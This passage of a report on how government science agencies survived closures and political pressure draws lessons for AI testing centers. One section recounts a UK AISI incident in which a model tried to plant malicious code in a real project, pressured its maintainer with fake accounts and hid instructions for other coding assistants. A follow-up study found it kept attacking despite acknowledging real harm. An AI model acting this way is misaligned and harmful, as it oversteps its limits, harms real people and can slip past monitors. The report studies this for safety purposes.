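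The argument for cutting disaster research would worry people who study rare accidents, including AI accidents. Fewer explosions may mean the danger has passed or the research worked, and no one can tell which from accident figures alone. CDC recognized the problem and promised to keep enough experts to help prevent "low probability but high impact events".

The program then spent nearly three decades at NIOSH before it faced closure again. On April 1, 2025, the health department sent layoff notices to 90% of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 employees, according to AIHA's *HHS Reverses NIOSH Staffing Cuts* (2026). Coal miners, firefighters and medical equipment manufacturers protested, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Hundreds of laid-off researchers at US workplace safety center are being reinstated*. The department soon brought back some staff, including those who ran a health monitoring program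 for miners in West Virginia. In May, however, Michigan Public (2025) reported that the department was still cutting more than 140 people who worked on mining safety in Pittsburgh and Spokane. Health checks for a specific group of miners were evidently easier to defend than research on explosions and machinery, although lawsuits as well as political pressure influenced which work was restored.

The program may also have been shrinking slowly long before anyone tried to abolish it. If the May figure covers most of the mining researchers in the two cities, the program had shrunk by up to two-thirds since the 413 posts arrived in 1996. The two counts may include different kinds of job, so the true decline could be smaller.

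The Spokesman-Review's *After 9 months of uncertainty, federal workplace safety agency NIOSH brings back* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next eight months. While courts considered challenges to the layoffs, the government paid the Spokane researchers to stay at home. President Trump asked Congress to cut NIOSH's budget by about 80%, to $73.2 million, and to leave out the Spokane divisions. Michael Baumgartner, Spokane's Republican congressman, wrote to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that the laboratory supported industries Trump had made a priority. On January 13, 2026, Kennedy reversed the layoffs without explanation. About 873 positions across NIOSH were eligible for reinstatement, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*. Karbal's *After a year of uncertainty, federal mine safety research employees in Pa* reports that these included roughly 100 in Pittsburgh's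 mining division.

Congress then gave NIOSH $366.8 million for the year, slightly more than before. Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington State, negotiated language in the bill protecting NIOSH's programs in seven states and the staff in place there on March 30, 2025, two days before the layoff notices. But many of those people were already gone when Congress acted. Two union stewards estimated that Spokane's mining division had lost about a quarter of its staff and that its other division, which studies work such as firefighting and commercial fishing, had lost about half, including its director and deputy director. Managers told one steward that they could not hire freely to fill the gaps. Jerry Poplin, a science manager who left after six months, said that nobody had maintained important equipment, outside partners had lost trust in the government, and some research would be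 "completely lost".

NIOSH did keep producing results. In August 2026 it reported that 32% of veteran underground coal miners in Central Appalachia had black lung disease, the highest rate since 1978 (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026). *Who Pays the Price?*, which recounts this finding and advocates for miners, also criticizes the administration for failing to enforce a 2024 limit on the silica dust that worsens the disease. A research program can survive and publish an alarming finding without persuading the government to act.

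Much of the Bureau of Mines disappeared, but its mine safety research probably survived because Congress could move it as a unit. The research had its own laboratories and staff in two cities, and an existing institute, NIOSH, already studied workplace hazards. Being a distinct unit may also have made the research easier to single out in 2025, when the proposed budget shrank NIOSH as a whole but left out the Spokane divisions. However, it also meant that local members of Congress knew exactly which programs they were defending.

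### The EPA's research office

The Office of Research and Development was the EPA's main scientific arm. It had 10 facilities and a structure designed to protect its science from politics, according to FOX 29's *EPA’s research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off* (2025). Its scientists studied subjects including how pollutants affect people and wildlife. Their results supported decisions by the rest of the EPA, which regulates air, water and chemicals.

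The plan to close the EPA's Office of Research and Development became public in March 2025. Eos' *Trump administration plans to fire more than 1000 EPA scientists* described documents, reviewed by the House Science Committee, that proposed dissolving the office. On July 18 the EPA announced that it was going ahead. Congress had voted on the closures of OTA and the Bureau of Mines, but the EPA presented this closure as its own reorganization.

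News reports in 2025 used several EPA staff figures that are easy to confuse. Many said that as many as 1,155 scientists in the research office could lose their jobs. That is exactly 75% of the office's 1,540 positions, and The Wildlife Society's *EPA shuts down key scientific office* describes the March plan as cutting up to 75% of its staff. The 1,155 is therefore almost certainly the upper limit in a plan, not a count of people dismissed. The figures for the whole agency are firmer. Its workforce fell from 16,155 in January to 12,448, or by nearly 23%. The EPA's claimed saving of $748.8 million (Michigan Public, 2025) also covers the wider cuts, so it doesn't show how much closing the research office saved.

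The EPA said closing its research office would save taxpayers' money and make its research more useful. It moved laboratory functions and hundreds of technical experts into the offices that handle air, water and chemicals, and set up a smaller Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions. The EPA said the new office would put science "at the forefront of rulemakings" and of technical help for states. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, supported a review of the agency's resources, including moving them between offices if necessary, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump administration shuts down EPA's scientific research arm*. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the closure "a travesty", and the president of the employees' union called the closed office "the heart and brain of EPA", according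 to PBS's *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*.

The EPA's argument about usefulness is worth taking seriously, because OTA's critics had complained that its studies came too late to affect decisions. A toxicologist who works beside the people writing a chemical rule is less likely to miss their deadline. But that toxicologist now reports to managers who need the rule finished, and may find it harder to study a substance that no current rule covers or to publish a result that weakens the rule. The old office reduced that pressure by keeping its scientists under separate management.

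It is not yet clear how much of the research had survived by late 2026. The July 2025 announcements describe one office closing, another opening and experts being reassigned, but these changes don't show which experiments continued. Better evidence would be the projects the transferred scientists still run, the papers they publish and the laboratories that remain open. Studies that follow the same lakes or the same group of children for years would be especially informative, because gaps in the measurements are hard to fill later.

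The office's reliance on one agency for nearly everything was probably the design choice that mattered most. Its bosses, main customers and most likely successors all worked for the EPA administrator. Once the administrator decided to close it, the people who depended on its work had little freedom to object in public.

### Users and successors

The three cases differ in who used the research and whether another body stood ready to take it.

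| | Who would miss the work? | Who could take it? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Committee leaders, though many new ones had never used it | The House chose the Congressional Research Service; the Senate refused | Reports saved, staff dispersed, function revived at GAO from 2002 |
| Mine safety research | Miners, unions and mining companies | The Energy Department, then NIOSH | 413 posts moved in 1996; layoffs announced in 2025 and reversed in 2026, with lasting staff losses |
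| EPA research office | The EPA's own regulators, and states | The EPA's other offices and a smaller new one | Experts divided among offices; the fate of many projects unclear |

Having users was not enough to save an agency. The mining industry wanted to keep the whole Bureau of Mines but failed. It may have had more influence over the pieces, because Congress told the Energy Department and NIOSH to consider industry's and labor's concerns when they divided the money. The NIOSH layoffs are stronger evidence that users matter. Miners and firefighters objected, members of both parties supported them, and the Department of Health and Human Services reversed itself. Its press office now mentions "coal miners and firefighters" when it explains what NIOSH is for. But the department never gave its reasons, and the lawsuits or the coming budget vote could have been decisive.

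The closure of the Bureau of Mines is the best evidence that having a successor agency matters. Functions that other agencies took over, such as mine safety and minerals information, continued, while two-thirds of the bureau's programs by value ended. This evidence is weakened by the fact that lawmakers probably try hardest to find a new agency for work they already value. A potential successor can also refuse or be unsuitable. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed moving OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service because it thought the merger would "substantially harm" the service, which was used to answering members' questions quickly.

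A program can also lose staff during a long period of uncertainty. The bureau's mine safety staff moved through two departments in about a year but stayed together, apparently because they kept their laboratories and knew where they were going. The Spokane researchers spent nine months on full pay without knowing whether they would get their jobs back, and about a quarter of the mining division left.

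If an AI testing center stopped its work, who would notice and who could take over would depend on the kind of work. If it stopped testing whether models help people build biological weapons, companies and security agencies would probably notice within weeks, and a government laboratory with cleared staff might be able to take over the tests. Research on whether models behave differently when nobody seems to be watching has fewer obvious users outside the field. It also needs access to unreleased models, which a new host would have to negotiate from scratch. A manager who wants that research to outlast the center could start by finding one agency or company that uses the results. The manager could also arrange for a second institution to take over the research, agreeing on which staff, software and access agreements would move while both institutions are still stable.

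## Science agencies that survived with a narrower mission

Some agencies have avoided closure by giving up part of their work. In the mid-1990s an American health research agency stopped advising doctors after back surgeons tried to have it abolished. The National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, stood by an unpopular test result in 1953 and lost its weapons laboratories in the reorganization that followed. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had to justify its research on military grounds after 1969 and passed some of it to a civilian agency.

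### The health research agency

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in 1989 to study which medical treatments work. From 1992 the agency published 19 clinical practice guidelines for doctors, each from a different panel of outside experts. The 1994 guideline on acute low back pain advised that few patients needed surgery.

Back surgeons stood to lose money. If Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, had restricted payment for an operation, private insurers would probably have followed, according to The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR*. An account quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* describes how an association of back surgeons tried to get the agency defunded. According to slides from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, a surgeon on the association's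 board founded another group to campaign to abolish the agency, and Sofamor Danek, which made spinal implants, sought a court order to block the guideline.

The surgeons' timing was good, because the new Republican majority in the House was looking for programs to cut. The House Budget Committee put the agency on a list of 140 to eliminate, and a House bill for 1996 gave it no money. Professional societies then lobbied the Senate. Bill Frist, a new Republican senator, later recalled that the Princeton economist Uwe Reinhardt came to him urgently asking for help while Frist was still unpacking. The Senate restored most of the agency's funding. AHCPR's *Appropriation History Table* records a fall from $159.4 million in 1995 to $125.2 million in 1996, or 21%. The Kaiser slides put the cut at 25%, and an agency spokeswoman later told Managed Care (1999) that "we were cut in half". Neither claim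 matches the official figures, though money for new projects may have fallen further, since the slides also mention "no new starts for years".

The agency stopped producing guidelines in 1996. Instead it paid research centers to review the evidence on particular treatments, and set up a clearinghouse for other organizations' guidelines. While a guideline might advise doctors against spinal fusion for ordinary back pain, a review would report what trials of the operation had found and leave a medical society or an insurer to draw the conclusion. In 1999 Congress renamed the agency the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which removed the word "policy" from its name. *Managed Care* reported that Congress meant to keep the agency away from anything that looked like policy making.

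The bargain kept the agency funded, with Congress voting it $205 million for fiscal year 2000, but the agency lost influence over treatment. According to Washington Monthly, it could no longer give Medicare explicit guidance on which procedures to cover, and many surgeons ignored the back pain guideline. The Kaiser slides also warn that such attacks discourage research on disputed treatments, where good evidence is most needed.

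The narrower mission did not end the attacks on AHRQ. The agency supports the US Preventive Services Task Force, an outside panel that advises on screening tests. AHRQ distanced itself from the panel's recommendation against routine mammograms for women under 50, and repeatedly delayed its advice against a prostate cancer test. Lin (2013) recounts that a House subcommittee still tried to eliminate AHRQ's budget in July 2012. In 2015 the House Appropriations Committee voted 30 to 21 for a bill that would have abolished the agency, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Could AHRQ Really Be Eliminated?* (2015). KevinMD's *Do these 3 things to save the AHRQ from extinction* (2015) argued that the agency's problem by then was that no influential Republican could see what it had accomplished, and no longer that it had powerful enemies. An agency that supplies evidence for other people's decisions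 offends fewer people, but its successes are also less visible.

AHRQ is now in a worse position than in 1995. On March 27, 2025, Health Secretary Kennedy announced a reorganization that would merge it with another office into an Office of Strategy. Congress rejected the merger and gave the agency $345 million for fiscal year 2026, a cut of 6.4%, according to Roll Call's *‘Nobody answers’* (2026). But layoffs had already begun, and AHRQ's staff fell from 298 in fiscal year 2024 to 103 in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*, and to about 90 by April 2026. Everyone who processed grants was gone. The agency returned $80 million of its 2025 money to the Treasury, and in March 2026 it cancelled every open grant competition, as FABBS's *What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026) reported.

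In July the agency told researchers it was halting at least 104 grants, many of them on patient safety. It had spent less than $15 million on grants that fiscal year and had issued no new ones for over a year, according to Allen's *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (2026). The next month AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Stopped Funding 150 Research Awards* (2026) reported 150 affected grants. AcademyHealth represents health services researchers and lobbies for the agency.

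The health department told Roll Call that it was returning AHRQ to its core mission and would award grants in the future. In court, the government argued that the law didn't require the agency to award grants at all, because Congress had provided a lump sum. GAO partly agreed in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a legal decision of October 7, 2026. It accepted that a lump sum gives an agency wide discretion over what to fund, and that instructions in committee reports do not bind the agency. But the agency still has to spend the money on a permitted purpose, and GAO found that the department had broken the law by withholding 2025 funds after laying off the grant staff. Three weeks later, it was still unclear how much of AHRQ's money was going to research, according to AcademyHealth's *Unanswered Questions Remain About AHRQ Funding and Grantmaking* (2026).

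The Office of Technology Assessment lost its appropriation but kept its authorization. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had both, and its research program still came close to stopping. The narrower mission it accepted in the 1990s can't fairly be blamed, since it had kept the agency going for almost 30 years and the 2025 layoffs hit much of the health department. But working on a subject as uncontroversial as patient safety evidently did not protect the agency.

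### The battery additive AD-X2

NIST, which hosts the US center, went through the best-known American dispute over a government test when it was called the National Bureau of Standards. The Bureau, like NIST today, belonged to the Commerce Department. It tested products for agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, and the Post Office, which investigated mail fraud. In 1952 this regulatory work cost $25,000, or 0.05% of the Bureau's budget, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*. The director, Allen Astin, lost his job over this work the next year.

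In the late 1940s, Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling AD-X2, a powder that its makers said could revive dead car batteries. The Bureau's chemists found that it was mostly sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate, two common salts they had long considered useless in batteries. Ritchie had many satisfied customers, but they had usually followed his instructions to recharge their batteries slowly after adding the powder, and slow charging can revive a weak battery without any additive. Few of them had slowly charged a second battery without the powder for comparison.

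Ritchie asked his distributors to write to their senators, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau in the second half of 1951. Astin tried to settle the matter in 1952 with a test based on Ritchie's procedure. The Bureau added AD-X2 to half the batteries at random, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's experts then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell which had been treated. The Bureau concluded that AD-X2 had no benefit.

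Ritchie rejected the result because the test had used a higher limit on acid concentration than his procedure allowed, which he called "a ruinous deviation". His procedure required testers to dilute the acid in any battery that went over the limit. AD-X2 itself made the liquid slightly denser, so the original limit could have led them to dilute only the treated batteries, which would have spoiled the comparison. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed to the higher limit a few days before the test, but nobody had put it in writing.

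The staff of the Senate Small Business Committee then asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to test AD-X2, and in December 1952 the committee announced that the results supported Ritchie. Its press release left out an MIT scientist's comment that he could not tell whether the effects would help a battery in normal use. When the Bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of eight findings, that treated batteries formed smaller bubbles while charging, and this happened only in acid so weak that the effect did not matter in a car.

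President Eisenhower took office in January 1953. His commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had promised to improve the climate for business. One of Weeks's assistant secretaries, Craig Sheaffer, decided the Bureau had treated a small businessman unfairly. In March Sheaffer stopped the Bureau from distributing information about battery additives and told Astin that Weeks wanted him to resign. Weeks told senators that the Bureau had not been objective because it discounted "the play of the market place".

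On April 3 employees found two dozen carnations at the gates with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. The Federation of American Scientists and the American Physical Society protested within days, and newspapers across the country criticized Weeks. As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, and many had other offers. Some worked on weapons, so the official in charge of that research warned that the whole program was in "extreme jeopardy". The protesters were defending a principle, but they were also threatening weapons research that the administration needed.

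Just before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, Weeks asked him to stay temporarily. On May 1 Astin defended the Bureau's values before about 500 physicists, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024). Sheaffer resigned, but Weeks reinstated Astin permanently in August, and Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

Before his dismissal, Astin had urged Weeks to arrange two outside reviews, one of the Bureau's operations and one of its science, and both went ahead. The National Academy of Sciences, an independent society that advises the government, appointed a committee under the metallurgist Zay Jeffries to examine the battery work. It reported in autumn 1953 that the work was of high quality and that the evidence supported the Bureau's conclusion about AD-X2. By then Weeks had already reinstated Astin, probably because of the protest.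 The review still mattered, because the Bureau no longer had to judge its own test.

The other committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Laboratories, recommended moving the weapons research to the military. About 2,000 people left the Bureau for new military laboratories, a transfer that NIST attributes only partly to AD-X2. Some scientists already thought the Bureau had taken on too much military work, so the loss was not simply a punishment. The damage to the disputed research was smaller but lasted longer. The Commerce Department had withdrawn the Bureau's main publication on battery additives, and staff had stored the copies in an attic. Astin got his job back and the Academy upheld his science, but as far as NIST's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on distributing the report.

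### ARPA and the Mansfield Amendment

The dispute over ARPA was about who should pay for research, not about the findings. By the late 1960s the agency funded a wide range of university science, including materials, behavior and computing. During the Vietnam War Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, argued that civilian agencies should fund general science. His amendment to the military authorization law for fiscal year 1970 allowed the Defense Department to fund only research with a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". A year later Congress weakened the rule to require only that the secretary of defense consider the research potentially related to a military function.

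Computing research was easy to describe as military work because ARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, had grown out of a program on command and control, meaning how commanders gather information and give orders. Its managers could present better computers, networks and AI as help for commanders. In 1971 the office began a five-year program to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Researchers still had to solve basic problems, but a general could understand the goal. It is unclear how much the amendment influenced the decision to start the program, since the office might have wanted a clear target anyway.

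From 1960, ARPA supported interdisciplinary materials research laboratories at universities, where physicists, chemists and engineers shared equipment. In 1972 the National Science Foundation took over all 12 and renamed them Materials Research Laboratories. The laboratories stayed on their campuses, so the change of funder was much less disruptive than the scattering of OTA's staff.

Some projects ended, including Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan its own route through a set of rooms. ARPA stopped funding it in 1972. The timing suggests that the amendment may have been a reason, but Shakey was also slow and could work only in a carefully prepared space, so ARPA might have ended the project anyway. Some of the institute's AI researchers moved to the speech program.

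Open-ended computing research in the United States probably survived the amendment, though people often say the amendment ended it. The strict rule applied for about a year, while the computing office lasted until 1986. In between, the office expanded the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and supported the design of the internet's basic protocols. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes the office as a largely successful way for a government to support basic research, though one whose problems eventually ended it.

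Spending figures also count against the claim, though less decisively. Federal funding for computer science research rose from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). These totals cover every agency, aren't adjusted for inflation, and wouldn't reveal a bad decade in between. They also don't separate open-ended research from work with a fixed goal. Official statistics do distinguish basic from applied research, but the Council warns that the distinction is increasingly hard to make in computing. If managers had relabeled basic research as applied, the statistics would show a drop in basic research that researchers might hardly have noticed.

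A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. ARPA's managers became more demanding in the 1970s, especially under George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975 and pressed AI researchers to show what the military would gain. Congress had relaxed the rule more than four years earlier, so Heilmeier was not obeying its strict wording. But the agency may have learned from the amendment to expect that question from Congress. Open-ended computing research probably continued with less freedom, and ARPA's later leaders were probably as responsible for the change as Mansfield was.

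### How far these methods carry over to AI testing

An AI testing center could follow AHRQ by giving up contested verdicts and publishing only methods and evidence. It might describe how to test whether a model helps a beginner make a biological weapon, and leave companies, insurers or regulators to decide what result is acceptable. This would suit the US center, whose host agency has long written voluntary standards. It would also give companies one less reason to complain.

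The method works less well for tests of unreleased models. When AHRQ stopped writing guidelines, medical societies could keep writing them because the trials were published. If a testing center stopped reporting what it found in unreleased models, few others could replace it, since only a handful of companies make the leading models and each decides who may examine them. An AI company can lobby against a testing center, as the back surgeons could against AHRQ, but it can also deny the center access to the evidence. A center that has to cut back should probably give up making recommendations before it gives up reporting findings, and give up its public rankings before its access to models.

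Getting outside scientists to defend the work depended on conditions that AI testers only partly share. Anyone could get a packet of AD-X2. The Bureau's samples came from a business association and from the agencies that wanted the tests, so Ritchie could not end the investigation by refusing to supply the product. MIT could also run its own tests, which caused the Bureau trouble at first but let the Bureau show why the results differed. Outside scientists can likewise test AI models that anyone can download, such as the Chinese models the US center has assessed. For an unreleased model, an academy's committee would need the company's permission to check the disputed result, and the company might have replaced that version by the time the committee met.

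A center could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance with each company that a named outside body may inspect the test records and, in a dispute, repeat the test on the same version. Both sides should also sign the test procedure, including details that seem as minor as the acid limit. Even then, outside reviewers may disagree more than the Academy's committee did. The Bureau had tested battery additives for over 30 years, while AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model has recognized a test.

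The threat to resign may also be weaker now. AI testers can easily find other jobs, as the Bureau's scientists could, but many of those jobs are at the companies they test. A government that wants less testing might be happy to see them go. In 1953 the Bureau's weapons work gave the administration a reason to keep the staff, and research that intelligence or defense agencies rely on might give a government a similar reason to keep an AI center's staff.

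Research that needs only public models could move to another funder, as ARPA's materials laboratories did. A university group that studies the internal workings of downloadable models can keep its software, computers and staff when a different agency takes over its funding. A group that tests unreleased models would also have to transfer its access agreements, as it would when changing hosts.

Where a program can move also depends on why it has to move. Mansfield objected to military money for general science but was content for a civilian agency to provide it, so the National Science Foundation could take the laboratories. If a president objects to the research question itself, other agencies under the same president offer little protection, and a manager would have to look to a foundation, a state or another country. That search could be slow, since even the materials laboratories took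 more than two years after the amendment to change hands.

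## Choosing research that more than one government will fund

A safety program is less likely to have to move to another institution if officials with different aims would each have a reason to pay for its research. Its manager can't know which political framing will come next, but can work out in advance which research would keep its support under each one, and hire people to do that research.

### A selection procedure

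The procedure has four steps.

1. List the lines of research the program could pursue.
2. For each frame, name someone who would use the results. This should be a particular office, company team or profession that would make a decision differently because of them. "The public" is too vague.
3. Write down what would end support for each line. An official might object to the subject, a company might withdraw access to its models, or the users might start doing the work themselves.
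4. Decide how many posts to give each line, after estimating how many would keep their funding under each frame.

UK AISI has done something like the second step in *Our Research Agenda*, which lists the groups it wants to influence: policymakers and security agencies that need to understand the risks, developers and governments that might adopt common standards, and AI companies that can fix the weaknesses UK AISI finds.

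The table below applies the first three steps to six lines of research. The entries are judgments, but they fit what happened at the two testing institutes, where weapons tests continued and work on bias ended.

| Line of research | Safety | Security | Competition | Consumer protection | What would end support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse evaluations | Developers deciding whether to release a model | Cyber and biological defense agencies | Officials comparing domestic and foreign models | Fraud investigators | Companies withdraw access |
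| Measurement science | Anyone who runs evaluations | Agencies buying AI | Standards bodies | Product testers | Managers treat it as overhead |
| Adversarial robustness | Developers | Military and intelligence users | Companies selling AI agents | Banks and payment firms | Companies do enough themselves |
| Interpretability | Alignment researchers | Agencies looking for backdoors | Developers of unreliable products | Auditors of automated decisions | No usable result before the budget runs out |
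| Loss-of-control studies | Developers and safety regulators | Agencies running AI agents on their own networks | No obvious user | Few users yet | Officials want only risks that tests can show today |
| Bias and misinformation | Developers | A few intelligence analysts | Companies seeking more customers | Civil rights and consumer regulators | An official objects to the subject |

Measurement science, which studies how to make evaluations accurate, is useful under every political framing. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An official who wants to know whether Chinese models are catching up needs to know about this cheating as much as a safety researcher does. But ministers rarely ask for better statistics, so a program manager should probably attach this work to evaluations that ministers do ask for.

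Interpretability research is easier to defend when researchers choose a limited problem. UK AISI's agenda gives the example of finding the situations in which a model would behave maliciously. Researchers could make progress on that without explaining everything inside the model, and a security agency could understand why it matters.

### The grants NSF ended in 2025

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling existing grants. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said NSF would no longer support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to restrict protected speech, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Many of the other cancelled grants aimed to help women and minorities enter science.

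Counts of canceled NSF grants vary by date and method. Nextgov/FCW reported about 430 grants worth $328 million, while AIP reported more than 1,000 cancellations between April 18 and 25, including joint grants to several institutions. By May 21 NSF had listed over 1,700, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). In November The Guardian (2025) put the total at nearly 2,000, of which NSF had reinstated 420.

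Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks cancelled grants, sorts 1,043 cancelled NSF grants by subject in its *NSF Summary*. Science education lost 417 grants and more than half of the $616 million involved, and the social and economic sciences lost 266 grants. Computing lost 85 grants worth $44.6 million. NSF had spent about $1 billion on computing research in 2024 alone, according to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026). Most computing research therefore apparently kept its funding, although these figures don't show how much of the cancelled work concerned AI safety.

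The cancellations support the table's warning about bias and misinformation. Like the closure of the Bureau of Mines, they also show that having users is not enough to keep funding. NSF cancelled grants on detecting deepfakes, election security and protecting computer-controlled machinery, all of which a security agency could use. It also ended two grants for GenderMag, a method for finding gender bias in software, which had a commercial purpose too because more inclusive software can reach more customers. When an official objects to a subject, a manager should probably score its support as zero under that official's frame, however many users it has.

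Some researchers may have lost grants because of their wording. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder was studying whether students' social media posts could teach people about AI. She told The Hechinger Report that her project had nothing to do with diversity programs, and guessed that officials had noticed the word "misinformation". Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a grant on immune cells in the retina that lost $490,000. The reason is unclear, but the grant mentioned the cells' "diversity". Checking a summary for words that officials have publicly attacked takes an hour, and could save a grant when wording is the only problem.

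A list that Senator Ted Cruz published in October 2024 gave researchers some warning. It named 3,483 NSF grants that he considered political, and slightly more than half of the grants NSF had ended by the following May were on it, according to Education Week (2025). But NSF had not ended most of the grants on the list. Such a list is useful for the third step of the procedure, but a program that isn't on it may still be at risk.

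Support inside the agency did not help much either. The Hechinger Report found that some NSF officers did not know that grants they oversaw had been cancelled. People outside the agency who use the research may therefore be more useful allies than the officials who know it best.

Reinstatement was slow and incomplete. In March 2026, grants that were still terminated had $693 million unpaid, according to Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026). In May, an appeals court ordered NSF and two other agencies to reinstate about $324 million in grants to University of California researchers, according to Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026). A small team could lose people while waiting for such a ruling, as the mine researchers in Spokane did.

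### Safety research at a security institute

UK AISI published its research agenda in May 2025, three months after changing its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The agenda prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that advanced AI makes much worse, and that a government is well placed to address. It covers every line of research in the table except bias.

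Much of UK AISI's research concerns loss of control. One team built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and planned to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The control team has built imitations of AI companies' software to test whether a supervised AI could steal a model or sabotage safety research. The alignment team is looking for mathematical guarantees that AI systems will stay honest even when far more capable than people. Although this alignment work is far from any immediate security threat, UK AISI lists it alongside work on cyberattacks.

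The agenda also makes the boundary around misinformation less clear. Kyle had ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, but UK AISI kept a team on "human influence", meaning how AI might manipulate people. In September 2025 it published a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. NSF might well have treated a similar proposal that year as misinformation research. The difference may be that the British work is about what AI systems do to people, while American officials objected to research that might lead to restrictions on what people say.

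UK AISI's public agenda is only a plan, and it leaves out some sensitive work. A study the institute published in October 2026 about a failure in its own testing is better evidence.

That July, UK AISI was running a routine misuse evaluation of how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, the models had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 test runs.

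During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined how far that explained the attack. They edited the summary of earlier steps that the model relies on during a long task, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the consequences of attacking.

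After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked after similar additions, despite answering that real people would be harmed. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question.

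This is alignment research, and UK AISI lists it under "Alignment" on its website. Companies and testing institutes can also use it for security. They monitor AI agents partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitors may miss an attack if an agent's reasoning wrongly treats the victims as simulated.

The study is good evidence that alignment research can continue under a security name, but weaker evidence that a security agency would start such research from scratch. UK AISI had an urgent reason to investigate its own failure and already had the right staff. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) described tests of whether models sabotage safety research, and four of the five researchers who wrote it later joined the Mythos 5 investigation. An institute with only cyber specialists could have secured its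 network, but would probably have struggled to explain the model's behavior within three months.

### Ten posts and four frames

In a hypothetical example of the procedure's last step, a program has ten posts to divide among misuse evaluations, interpretability and bias audits. The score for a line of research under a political frame is the fraction of its posts that would keep their funding, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

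| Line of research | Safety | Security | Competition | Consumer protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse evaluations | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bias audits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The manager first considers giving all ten posts to misuse evaluations. The alternative is to put four in misuse evaluations, four in interpretability and two in bias audits. Under a security frame, this mix would keep six posts: four in misuse evaluations, two in interpretability and none in bias audits.

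| Plan | Safety | Security | Competition | Consumer protection | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on misuse evaluations | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| The 4-4-2 mix | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The mix loses half a post on average and saves one post in the worst case. With these scores, no other division of the ten posts has a better worst case. Bias auditing has the lowest average support, but without it, any combination of misuse evaluations and interpretability would keep only five posts under a consumer protection frame.

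Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how small the program can get before it stops working. The mix is better if the program needs six people to keep its tests running. If five are enough, the manager might prefer the higher average. The choice also depends on how likely each frame is. If a security frame has a 50% chance and the other three are equally likely, a program with ten misuse posts would keep 8.3 of them on average, compared with 6.7 for the mix.

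The result also depends heavily on the invented scores. If support for misuse evaluations under competition and consumer protection were 0.6 instead of 0.5, ten misuse posts would keep at least six under every frame, matching the mix's worst case with a higher average. If interpretability scored 0.25 under security instead of 0.5, the mix would keep only five posts under that frame and lose its advantage. Nobody can predict political support that precisely, so a manager should try several plausible sets of scores and be suspicious of a plan that looks best under only one of them.

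The arithmetic holds only if officials judge each line of research separately. NSF mostly chose which grants to end by subject, but AERA reported that nearly 200 were ended as part of a wider termination of grants to Harvard University. A varied mix of research offers little protection when officials object to the institution. It could increase the risk if a minister who dislikes bias audits turns against the office that houses them. A manager who wants the audits as insurance might therefore place them with a partner, such as a university or a consumer regulator.

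### Working with ethics researchers

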